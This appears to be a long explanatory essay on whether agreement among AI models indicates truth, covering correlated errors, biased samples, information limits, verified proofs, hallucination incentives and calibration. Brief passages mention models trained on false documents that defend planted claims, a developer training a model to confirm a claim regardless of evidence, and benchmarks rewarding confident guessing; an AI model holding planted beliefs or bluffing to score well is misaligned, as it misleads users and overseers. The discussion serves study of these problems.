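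Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in the 1980s. Suppose some internal state occurs whenever a system is shown a dog, but also when it is shown a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog", in which case the system is sometimes wrong, or "dog or badly lit horse", in which case it is always right. We can't tell which it means from the correlation between the state and the animals. If two networks both respond this way, their representations match, but the match doesn't show what either represents.

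One answer to Fodor's problem, favoured by Landau and Keren, is that a state's meaning depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. For example, suppose two models sort the same claims into the same two groups, but one answers "true" to claims in the first group and "false" to those in the second, while the other does the reverse. Each claim has the same neighbours in both models, so the neighbour score is 1, yet the models give opposite answers about every claim.

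Usama and Chang tested whether models use some of the information they share. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's internal numbers whether its answer would be right, and applied it to other models. It was correct 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% it would have scored by always predicting the more common outcome. When they removed the information the classifier relied on, only about 5.5% of a model's answers changed on problems that most models solved. Models can therefore share information that has little effect on their answers, though this method would miss information encoded in a more complicated way.

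### When models make the same mistakes

Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the models make mistakes independently. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about votes between two options, where voters make errors independently and each has the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If it is below one half, the majority's probability of being right approaches 0.

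Suppose five models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

If all five always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

Real models probably fall between these extremes. Suppose all five have learned the same false answer to 10% of the questions, and err independently on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right 89% of the time. Adding more models cannot raise this above 90%.

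Shared errors reduce the value of a unanimous answer even more. Suppose five models all answer yes to a question where yes and no are equally likely, and the odds that any one model's answer is right are 4 to 1. If their errors are independent, the odds that the unanimous answer is right are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If the models share false answers to 10% of the questions, the odds are only about 5 to 1, barely better than for a single model, because most of their unanimous errors come from the questions on which they learned the same falsehood.

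Usama and Chang's data show that real models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. On average, their 14 models solved about half of the 800 problems. If the models had succeeded independently of one another, ten or more would have failed on fewer than a tenth of the problems, and ten or more would have solved fewer than a tenth. In fact, ten or more failed on 25% of the problems, and ten or more solved 28%. This is partly because some problems are harder than others, but shared failures remove the advantage of a vote whatever their cause.

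Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

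An accurate model can therefore be a poor check on another accurate model. It makes fewer mistakes than a weaker model, but the other model is more likely to share them. Some of this overlap may come from the questions. If strong models miss only the questions with the most plausible wrong options, or those whose official answer is wrong, they will often choose the same option.

Language models can also give similar answers when a question has no correct one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, studied how language models respond to open-ended requests. In one example, the researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and collected 50 responses from each. Most of the 1,250 responses fell into two groups, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. Neither comparison is wrong, but a person who asks several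 models to get different ideas may get the same one each time.

### A shared world, shared data or shared design

When networks learn from different kinds of data and still agree, a natural explanation is that the data come from the same world. Huh and colleagues found such agreement in colours as well as between pictures and captions. They arranged colours by how often they occur close together in photographs, and separately by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports similar convergence among networks that learn to predict how an environment behaves, within limits set by their architecture.

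Pictures and text show the same world, but people also choose what to photograph and what to write about, and Ramidi and Scharp note that all the data come from human life on Earth. The shared structure could therefore reflect human interests and senses as well as the world itself.

Shared data can explain why models agree about dragons, and about falsehoods that appear often enough in training text. Companies train their models on much of the same web text, and Usama and Chang cite 2025 research by Li and colleagues, which found that overlap in data and tasks is a cause of similar representations. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy found that models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation shrinks with the square root of its frequency, so a word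 100 times as common would have about a tenth of the noise.

As with the coin learners and the faulty camera, this kind of agreement doesn't show that the data are accurate. If a common word appears mostly in misleading sentences, more text will make the models agree more closely on a misleading representation of it.

Shared design explains why untrained networks resemble each other, and may partly explain why models with the same architecture make similar errors. Design can also hide similarity, because some apparent differences between models come from how each one lays out its numbers. When Bangachev and colleagues subtracted each model's average representation and scaled all the vectors to the same length, agreement between models consistently rose.

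These explanations can all be true at once, but they fit different kinds of agreement. A shared world explains why models agree on correct answers in arithmetic better than it explains why they give the same wrong answer, unless the evidence available to them favours that answer. The overlap in errors between accurate models from different companies is therefore better evidence of shared data or similar training methods than of convergence on the truth.

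An experiment could separate these causes by changing one at a time. Talkie and its modern twin have the same architecture but learned from different texts, so mistakes they share on questions a reader in 1930 could have answered are less likely to come from copying the same documents. Mistakes shared by two different architectures trained on the same text would be less likely to come from the architecture.

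## Do more data, more computation or more intelligence guarantee correct answers?

More data, computation or intelligence can each correct some mistakes, but none guarantees a correct answer. A larger data set reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to who or what is missing from it. With more computation, a learner can work out more of what follows from its data and assumptions, but it can't fill in missing facts. A more intelligent learner makes better use of its evidence and can look for more, but some questions need evidence or time that it doesn't have.

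### When a small sample beats a huge one

Suppose a country has 231.6 million eligible voters, and half of them support a candidate. A poll gets answers from 0.95% of the supporters and 1.05% of everyone else, about 2.3 million people in total. Supporters therefore give 0.95/2.00, or 47.5%, of the answers, and the poll underestimates the candidate's support by 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of only 400 people would typically miss by about the same amount.

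Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of any sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answers, 0.01 in this poll, and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the answers in the population, which is 0.5 when half say yes. The correlation between answering the poll and supporting the candidate, ρ, measures the quality of the data. It would be zero if supporters and others were equally likely to answer. In this poll it is about −0.005, and −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 is −0.025, the error of 2.5 points.

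The formula comes from algebra alone. Let R be 1 for people who answer and 0 for the rest. The sample average minus the true average equals the covariance of R with people's opinions, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the spread of opinions, σ, times the spread of R, √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula above. The formula assumes that the recorded answers are true. Faulty recording, like that of the coin learners' camera, would add a further error.

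A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. If we set this equal to the poll's error, we get the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

For f = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, the result is 404. Meng chose this correlation because he found one of about that size in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report their preference in that survey.

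Treating the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would give a margin of error of about 0.06 points, but the real error is about 40 times as large. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because a larger biased sample makes people more confident in a wrong number. If ten times as many people answered and the correlation stayed the same, the error would fall to 0.75 points, but those 23 million answers would be about as accurate as 4,400 random ones.

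Random selection works better because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 0.00007 in a population of this size. Without random selection, we can't calculate ρ from the sample, since everyone in the sample answered. Meng could calculate it only because the true result was known after the election.

Vaccination records provided a similar check in 2021. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and one by the Census Bureau collected about 75,000 every two weeks. In May 2021 these two surveys overestimated the vaccinated share by 17 and 14 percentage points. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with only about 1,000 responses per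 survey, was 4.2 points too high in mid-May, and its margins of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 surveys.

In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The official count may have been wrong, but even if it was off by 5%, the two large surveys would still have been at least 14 and 11 points too high.

The Facebook survey was wrong partly because it had too few people without college degrees, who were less likely to be vaccinated, and its organizers did not correct for education. The Census Bureau corrected for education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues conclude that every step of recruitment and weighting matters. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had no internet at home. But a small survey can be just as biased as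 a large one, and two of three other small and medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure.

Meng's formula applies to averages, and a language model learns far more than one average, so we can't use it to calculate how many randomly chosen documents would be as informative as the web. The same kind of error can still occur, because people who write a lot online differ from people who don't. If a developer collects more text from the same sources, the model will learn more precisely what those sources contain, including whatever they overreport.

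### What computation can and can't add

Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and tells a learner only that it is red. The learner would have needed two yes-or-no questions to identify the suit and now needs only one, so the colour gave it one bit of information about the suit. However much it computes, the learner cannot work out from the colour alone whether the card is a heart or a diamond.

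This is a simple case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory:

I(X; g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y)

X is a fact about the world, Y is the data and g is any calculation on the data. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which the data reduce a learner's uncertainty about X. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) includes a short proof that I(X; g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y), which means that a calculation on the data can't provide more information about X than the data do. A learner with both the data and the result of the calculation knows no more about X than one with only the data, who could do the calculation too. A learner with only the result can't know more than one with both.

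A calculation can also throw information away. Developers often reduce data to a few features before a program learns from them. *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge* (Díaz-Pachón, Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) proves that with too few features, a learner can never gain full knowledge, however large the data set. The paper defines learning as coming to believe something true, and knowledge as believing it for the right reason, which requires an accurate picture of the situation that makes it true. A learner that records only the colour of cards can become certain that a card is red but can't know that it is the queen of hearts.

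Assumptions can make the same data more useful. The coin learners with the faulty camera saw 70% heads. If they knew that the camera misreads a quarter of all tails as heads, they could solve p + 0.25 × (1 − p) = 0.7 and get the true share, 0.6. Without that knowledge, they could not determine the true share with any amount of the same kind of data or computation.

The inequality doesn't account for how hard a calculation is. For example, 8,633 is the product of the primes 89 and 97. In standard information theory, anyone who has the number already has its factors, but a learner that can't find them in time would still benefit from being told them.

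*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures information relative to the learner's computing power. By this measure, computation can create information that a limited learner can use. One of its examples is AlphaZero, which learned to play board games better than any human. It received only the rules and a learning procedure, with no human games, and computed everything else by playing against itself.

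Some computation produces nothing that a learner can use. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of 48 updates to a row of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every update, a fixed rule set each cell's new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. With one rule, the model quickly learned a simple repeating pattern. With another, the results looked random and the model found no structure in them. With a third, the model improved slowly and learned many partial regularities. All three rules took the same amount of computation to produce the data.

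In another experiment, they hid some cells of the starting row and had the model predict the row after four updates. Hiding h cells leaves 2^h possible starting rows. The model's total surprise settled at h bits, the amount of information in the hidden cells, and more training could not reduce it. The computation needed to reach that limit grew exponentially with h.

### Proofs that a computer can check

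If a mathematical statement has a proof, its truth follows from the axioms, so a system can establish it by computation without new observations. AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The later score is for a corrected set of problems, so the two are not exactly comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

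A program can check a model's answers to FrontierMath problems against known answers, but new theorems have no known answers to check against. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to verify without expert review. One alternative to expert review is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments and then translated each into Lean.

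On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned some of the others could contain problems.

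The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that it also revised 14 others, in some cases changing only citations or the wording of statements. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, since checking had barely begun. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

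A Lean proof rules out a sign error of this kind, provided that Lean itself works correctly. But it proves only the statement as written, which may not be the one intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean would accept a proof of this trivial claim, and a person would have to notice the mistake. So experts still need to read the statements and definitions, though they can leave checking the individual steps to Lean.

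Computation also doesn't guarantee that a system will find a proof. OpenAI's model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the company says thousands remained unsolved. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish those too, because without them nobody can tell which kinds of problem the model fails at. Some statements have no proof to find. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that covers basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable.

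### Why training can reward confident mistakes

Language models often state false claims as fluently as true ones, partly because of how they are trained. During pretraining, the model's penalty for each word is −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability it gave to the word that came next. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* explains that a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty under this rule by reporting the probabilities it believes. But the model is forecasting what a text will say, and the text may be false. If 80% of the texts on some subject repeat a myth, the best forecast gives the myth a probability of 80%.

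Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model can make errors even if its training text contains none. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about someone's birthday, and it has never seen the date. The best forecast it can make gives each date a probability of about 1/365. To write the sentence, however, it has to choose one date. Because people rarely write about birthdays tentatively, the model states that date as fact, and it is wrong about 364 times out of 365.

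A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, because there is no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate for such facts to the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, they expect a model to get at least about 20% wrong just after pretraining.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so developers who select models by their test scores favour the ones that guess.

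Kalai and colleagues propose that tests announce a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − 3 × (1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. A model does best by answering when it is more than 75% sure and abstaining otherwise.

Penalizing wrong answers removes the incentive to bluff, but it works only if the model's confidence is accurate. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents mostly defended the planted claims when challenged. A penalty might not stop such a model from giving a false answer, because the model could be confident that the answer is true.

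### What a better reasoner can add

A better reasoner can learn more from the same number of observations. Suppose a learner has to find a number between 1 and a million by asking yes-or-no questions. Asking about one number at a time takes about 500,000 questions on average, while asking each time whether the number is in the upper half of the remaining range takes at most 20.

A more intelligent system may also see patterns in old data that the people who collected them missed. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* illustrates this with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never discovered the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records to show that planets move in ellipses. An AI trained to predict what Brahe would write down next would do better if it worked out how planets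 move.

Finzi and colleagues observed something similar in a small experiment. They generated sequences of eight symbols in which the probabilities for the next symbol depended on the current one. They gave the model some of these probabilities and hid the others. The model learned to use the ones it was given and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. The program that generated the data didn't need to estimate them, so the model had learned a skill that the program didn't have.

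But good predictions don't always require the true law. Before Kepler, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well with systems of circles moving on circles. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, and presents its argument as a claim about what is possible in principle. Kepler also depended on Brahe's measurements, which were unusually accurate for their time. With less accurate ones, he might not have been able to distinguish the ellipse from a circle.

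A better reasoner can also think of new hypotheses. The learner in an earlier example considered only two possibilities for a coin, a 50% or an 80% chance of heads, and became certain of 50% even though about 60% of the tosses landed heads. A more capable learner would notice the mismatch and consider 60%. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the data are about 560 million times as probable if the chance of heads is 60% as they are if it is 50%, so the learner would favor 60% even if it had given that hypothesis a prior probability of one in a million.

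When existing data can't distinguish between hypotheses, a capable learner can look for an experiment that would, such as the randomized trial in the exercise and sleep example. Someone has to think of that trial and then carry it out.

The opposing view is that every reasoner has limits. *Experimental Epistemology*, an essay on machine learning, quotes Monica Anderson's claim that "All intelligences are fallible" and offers it as a hint for AI designers, but gives no argument for it. Putnam's construction provides one for learners that predict sequences, since it defeats any computer program. The claim is less convincing for narrow tasks, because a program can play noughts and crosses without making mistakes. The claim also doesn't imply that all intelligences are equally fallible. For most purposes, we would rather rely on a learner that is wrong once in a million answers than on one that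 is wrong once in ten.

Stronger arguments against such a guarantee come from limited evidence, limited time and chance. For example, 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so if a number is picked at random between 1 and 2 million, even a perfect questioner with only 20 questions will find it at most about 52% of the time.

A learner can have all the information it needs and still not have enough time to work out the answer. If it could recover 100 hidden binary digits only by trying every combination, it would need about 40,000 years to test them all, even at a billion billion combinations a second. A more intelligent learner might find a shortcut, but there is no guarantee that every problem has one.

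Chance also limits how accurate a learner's predictions can be. If a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads and the learner knows nothing else about each toss, its best strategy is to predict heads every time, and it will be wrong 40% of the time.

Both sides can accept all these examples. They disagree about how much undiscovered knowledge is already in the data people have collected, and how many experiments a reasoner could replace with calculations from known physics, chemistry and biology. If both amounts are large, a very capable system could make many discoveries before it needed new observations. Otherwise, it would soon have to wait for laboratories and clinical trials, as people do.

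### A proof, a drug, a forecast and a lost event

New data matters least when the question is whether a mathematical statement is true. A better reasoner may find a proof that others missed, and a computer can then check it. But the reasoner can still run out of time, and if the statement is one of those Gödel described, it can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms the reasoner uses.

A drug's effect depends on facts about the body that may not have been measured yet. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%. In a trial with 20 patients in each group, chance typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 16 percentage points, so no analysis of the recoveries could reliably detect a 10-point improvement. With 400 in each group, the chance variation falls to 3.5 points. A better reasoner might need fewer patients if it found a more sensitive measurement than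 recovery, but it can't speed up a side effect that takes five years to appear.

Hospital records could provide millions of cases without a trial, but doctors don't choose treatments at random. Suppose they give the drug mainly to people who are severely ill:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are severely ill | 90% | 10% |
| Recovery rate, mild cases | 90% | 80% |
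| Recovery rate, severe cases | 40% | 30% |
| Recovery rate, all cases | 45% | 75% |

The drug helps both groups, yet patients who take it recover much less often overall. A careless analyst would conclude that the drug is harmful, and more records would only make them more certain. A good analyst would compare equally ill patients, but if the records don't include how ill each patient was, or anything related to it, they can only suspect the problem and ask for better data.

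Distant forecasts are harder because small errors can grow. Suppose an error in measuring the atmosphere doubles every two days. Measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend a useful weather forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by roughly 1,000. Finzi and colleagues point out that a learner that can't predict the exact state of such a chaotic system may still learn how often different states occur. A forecaster might estimate well how many rainy days a city will have in the 2050s without knowing whether it will rain there on 3 July 2050.

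Forecasts about society also depend on decisions that people haven't made yet, and a published forecast can influence those decisions. A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 30% was right. We need to check whether about 30% of many such forecasts came true. For events decades away, a forecaster gets that feedback too late to learn much from it.

How much anyone can learn about a past event depends on the traces it left. If someone tossed a fair coin alone in 1900 and told nobody the result, and no trace of it survives, the probability of heads will stay at 50% for any reasoner. The data-processing inequality implies that studying the surviving evidence cannot yield more information about an event than that evidence contains.

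But an event that nobody wrote down may have left other traces. Nobody recorded that the ancestors of many living people had children with Neanderthals, but geneticists discovered it from DNA in bones and in people alive today. Those traces had existed for tens of thousands of years before anyone knew how to read them. A more capable reasoner would probably find more such traces, so we often can't tell in advance which past events are impossible to discover.

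## Are the outputs of such systems facts or opinions?

An output can state a fact and still be the system's opinion, because "opinion" has two meanings. It can mean a fallible judgement about a matter that has a true answer, such as a doctor's second opinion about a lump. It can also mean a claim that no observation or proof could settle, such as that mercy matters more than justice. Most of the outputs discussed so far are opinions in the first sense, but some also depend on values.

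### Five outputs

| Output | Does the question have a true answer? | What could show that the output is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "17 × 24 = 408" | Yes | Doing the sum again |
| "This patient has pneumonia" | Yes | Further tests, or the course of the illness |
| A credit score that means a 20% chance of default | Yes, since the borrower will either default or repay | The records of many borrowers with the same score |
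| "*Casablanca* is the best film of the 1940s" | Only once someone chooses a standard | Nothing, until someone chooses a standard such as audience ratings |
| "It is wrong to break a promise to save money" | Philosophers disagree | No observation by itself |

A decision can combine both kinds of opinion, a forecast and a value judgment. Suppose a bank earns $10 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses $50 if not. If it forecasts a 20% chance of default, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −$2, so it refuses. A public lender with the same forecast also counts a benefit of $5 to each borrower who repays. It expects 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 50 = $2, so it lends. The decisions differ only because the lenders value different things.

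A model's output can be both a fact and an opinion. If a model diagnoses pneumonia and the patient has it, the diagnosis states a fact. It is also the model's judgement, because the model inferred it from an X-ray and could have been wrong. Whether the diagnosis is true depends on the patient's lungs, so calling it "only the model's opinion" does not help us decide whether to believe it.

### Where a claim came from

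In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) give the example of a system trained only on European texts from before 1500, which would put the Earth at the centre of the universe. A system trained on modern texts puts the Sun at the centre of the solar system, and that answer is true even though the system's training explains it just as fully. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

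A system's history does matter if it shows that the system would have given the same answer whether or not that answer was true. Suppose we give a claim a probability of 50%, and we ask a model that confirms 90% of true claims of this kind and 10% of false ones. If the model confirms the claim, our probability rises to 90%. We then learn that a developer trained the model to confirm this claim regardless of the evidence. The likelihood ratio is now 1, which means the model's answer is no longer evidence for or against the claim, so our probability returns to 50%.

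### Opinions in mathematical form, or instrument readings?

In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes models as opinions embedded in mathematics, because someone has to choose which data a model uses and what counts as success. One of her examples, a system in Washington, D.C., scored teachers partly by changes in their pupils' test results. A rise in results is a fact, but crediting it to the teacher is a fallible judgement. The decision to treat test results as a measure of good teaching involves values. O'Neil's description fits that decision better than it fits all of a model's outputs, because a model built for a questionable purpose can still make accurate forecasts.

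Another view treats outputs as instrument readings, like those of a thermometer, which we judge by how far off they usually are and don't regard as opinions. This works well for a narrow task, but the error rate alone is not enough to judge how likely a particular output is to be right. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of a disease, wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, and 1% of those tested have the disease. Among 1,000 people, it flags 9 who are ill and 99 who are healthy, so a positive result is right only about 8% of the time.

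An instrument's error rate also applies only to the conditions in which someone measured it. The models that detect diabetic eye disease, for example, gave less consistent results with a new type of camera. A chatbot answers questions about arithmetic, medicine and local history in the same conversation, and no single error rate covers them all. If a user asks it to name the best film of the 1940s, nobody can measure its error until someone chooses a standard for judging films.

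### Are language models indifferent to the truth?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar does care, since a liar has to know the truth to hide it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this definition to language models. They distinguish soft bullshit, produced without concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which is also meant to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They argue that language models produce at least the soft kind.

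The three philosophers restate their view in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, where they object to calling a model's errors "hallucinations". When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his normally reliable eyesight has failed. A language model, they say, is built only to produce humanlike text, so nothing has failed when the text is false. By the same reasoning, its true statements are bullshit too. They also worry that words like "hallucination" shift blame from the people who build and use these programs to the programs.

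One reply is that imitating text is only part of the training. Munn and colleagues report that OpenAI told the people who rated answers for its early model InstructGPT to look for truthful ones. Developers can also reward answers that a program has verified. These methods give a model's outputs some connection to the truth, though raters can only reward what seems true to them.

Hicks and colleagues also see little reason to think that outputs are connected to any internal representation. The probe in the experiments with planted claims is some evidence against this view, although it may have detected what the training documents supported rather than what was true.

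Even if models are indifferent to the truth, they can be reliable, just as a thermometer can be accurate without caring about the temperature. Hicks and colleagues could accept this, since their claim is about what kind of activity a model performs and who should answer for its mistakes. How often the outputs are true is a separate question, which we can only answer by checking them.

### Truth as a product of training choices

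Munn and colleagues think language models combine several theories of truth. A claim is true on a consensus theory if everyone agrees on it, on a correspondence theory if it matches reality, on a coherence theory if it fits a wider system of claims, and on a pragmatic theory if it is useful. The researchers compare pretraining to the consensus theory because a model tends to repeat what its training texts state most often. The 40 people who rated answers for InstructGPT then brought in their own knowledge of reality and their sense of what was helpful.

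Researchers gave several sizes of GPT-3 and InstructGPT the words "Two plus two equals" 100 times each and allowed one word in reply. Larger models were more likely to get it wrong, in some cases a quarter of the time, probably because George Orwell's *1984* made "two plus two equals five" a famous falsehood. Answers to "one plus one equals" and "three plus three equals" varied much less. Tuning with human ratings removed the error from all but one of the models.

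Munn and colleagues conclude that training choices construct a particular version of truth, but a narrower reading fits the experiment equally well. The opening words could come from an arithmetic book or a novel, and tuning changed which one the model continued. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the sum has two answers. Munn and colleagues themselves warn that a purely social view of truth can lead people to deny any claim they like, and they want to combine that view with tests against reality.

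When the researchers asked ChatGPT, it answered "five", which is right if the question is what the Party announces in Orwell's novel. A report of what someone believes can be true even though the belief is false. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models handle this distinction. If a user says they believe that people use only 10% of their brains, and then asks whether they believe it, the right answer is yes. The models often failed to acknowledge a user's false belief, even when they could acknowledge a true one. They did better when the question attributed the false belief to a third person. Newer models may make this mistake less often.

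### How to grade a fallible judgement

A system that gives probabilities can be calibrated, which means that of all the claims to which it gives a probability of 70%, say, about 70% turn out to be true. Calibration alone is not enough to make a forecast useful. Suppose 100 patients come to a clinic and 40 of them have a certain disease. Three models give each patient a probability of being ill:

| | Probability for the first 50 patients (35 ill) | Probability for the other 50 (5 ill) | Brier score |
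|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Model 2 | 70% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Model 3 | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

Models 1 and 2 are both calibrated, but model 1 doesn't distinguish between the patients. Model 3 separates them into the same two groups as model 2, but its probabilities are too extreme.

The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures both faults at once:

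Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and lower scores are better. For model 2, the score is (35 × 0.3² + 15 × 0.7² + 5 × 0.9² + 45 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.15.

The square gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, their expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

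The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports, and the second is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Model 1 gives one of the first 50 patients a 40% chance of having the disease, and model 2 gives the same patient 70%. Both models are calibrated. The patient either has the disease or doesn't, and each percentage is a judgement based on the information the model uses. Model 2's judgement is better because it uses more information.

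Scores of this kind require an outcome, which a pure value judgement doesn't have. If a model forecasts how many people on a panel would condemn a broken promise, we can score the forecast against their votes. That score measures only how well the model predicts the panel's votes, and the panel could be wrong about promises.

### Can the same evidence justify two answers?

When two systems differ because they have different information, pooling it may resolve the difference. Philosophers disagree about whether more than one attitude to a claim can be rational given the same evidence. Permissivists hold that it can. The uniqueness thesis holds that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude, and Willard-Kyle (2017), in *Do great minds really think alike?*, names Richard Feldman and Roger White as defenders.

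White argued in 2005 that permissivism makes reasoning look pointless. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits believing either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. A juror who took a pill that produced one of these beliefs at random would then hold a belief that the evidence permits. If studying the evidence is no more likely to lead to the truth than taking the pill, the juror seems to have no reason to study it.

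Willard-Kyle defends a strong form of permissivism, in which two people with the same evidence can sometimes rationally hold contradictory beliefs. They may consider different hypotheses because they are interested in different questions. They may also have different standards, for example if one gives more weight to simplicity and the other to how much a theory explains. A permissivist can reply to White that a person with such standards is not choosing at random, because by those standards the evidence favours one answer.

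Learners A and C, for example, estimated the chance of heads at 0.75 and 0.53 from the same ten tosses because they started with different priors. A defender of uniqueness must say that at most one of these estimates is rational, and must identify the right prior to tell us which. Goodman's puzzle about "grue" and the dispute over universal machines show how hard that is. A permissivist can accept both estimates, but then has to explain why A should keep its own after learning that C's is equally rational.

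The random seed is a harder case for permissivists. Two copies of a network can give opposite diagnoses because their random starting weights differed. Even if we describe the copies as having different standards, nobody chose those standards or could give a reason for them. Anyone who relies on one copy is in a similar position to White's juror with the pill. A defender of uniqueness would take the disagreement as a sign that at least one copy has misjudged the evidence, and might suspend judgement or average the two outputs.

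Neither side thinks both diagnoses can be true, since the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Permissivism is a view about which beliefs are reasonable, not which are true.

### If models came to agree about values

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Anti-realists deny this, for instance because they think that moral claims express attitudes, or that all such claims are false. The political judgements of current language models change with their training text. If future models came to agree on moral questions, realists and anti-realists would interpret that agreement differently.

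Agreement between independent measurements of the speed of light is evidence because the speed of light affects the instruments' readings. A moral realist could likewise take agreement between models as evidence that they had discovered moral truths, but would have to explain how those truths influence what a model learns, or how a model could reach them by reasoning, as it reaches theorems.

An anti-realist would look for causes of moral agreement that don't involve moral truths. In *Ethics* (1977), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that different ways of life explain moral disagreement between societies better than different perceptions of objective values do. A similar argument applies to agreement between models. If they learn from the same human texts and their makers tune them to please similar people, they would come to share values even if there were no moral truths.

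Both sides can accept that agreement between models proves little when it comes from shared training text. They would disagree more sharply if models with very different training still agreed. Some philosophers define the right answer to a moral question as the one that suitably informed and careful reasoners would agree on. For them, agreement reached by good reasoning would come close to making an answer right. This resembles the reading of Peirce on which truth is whatever inquiry ends up with.

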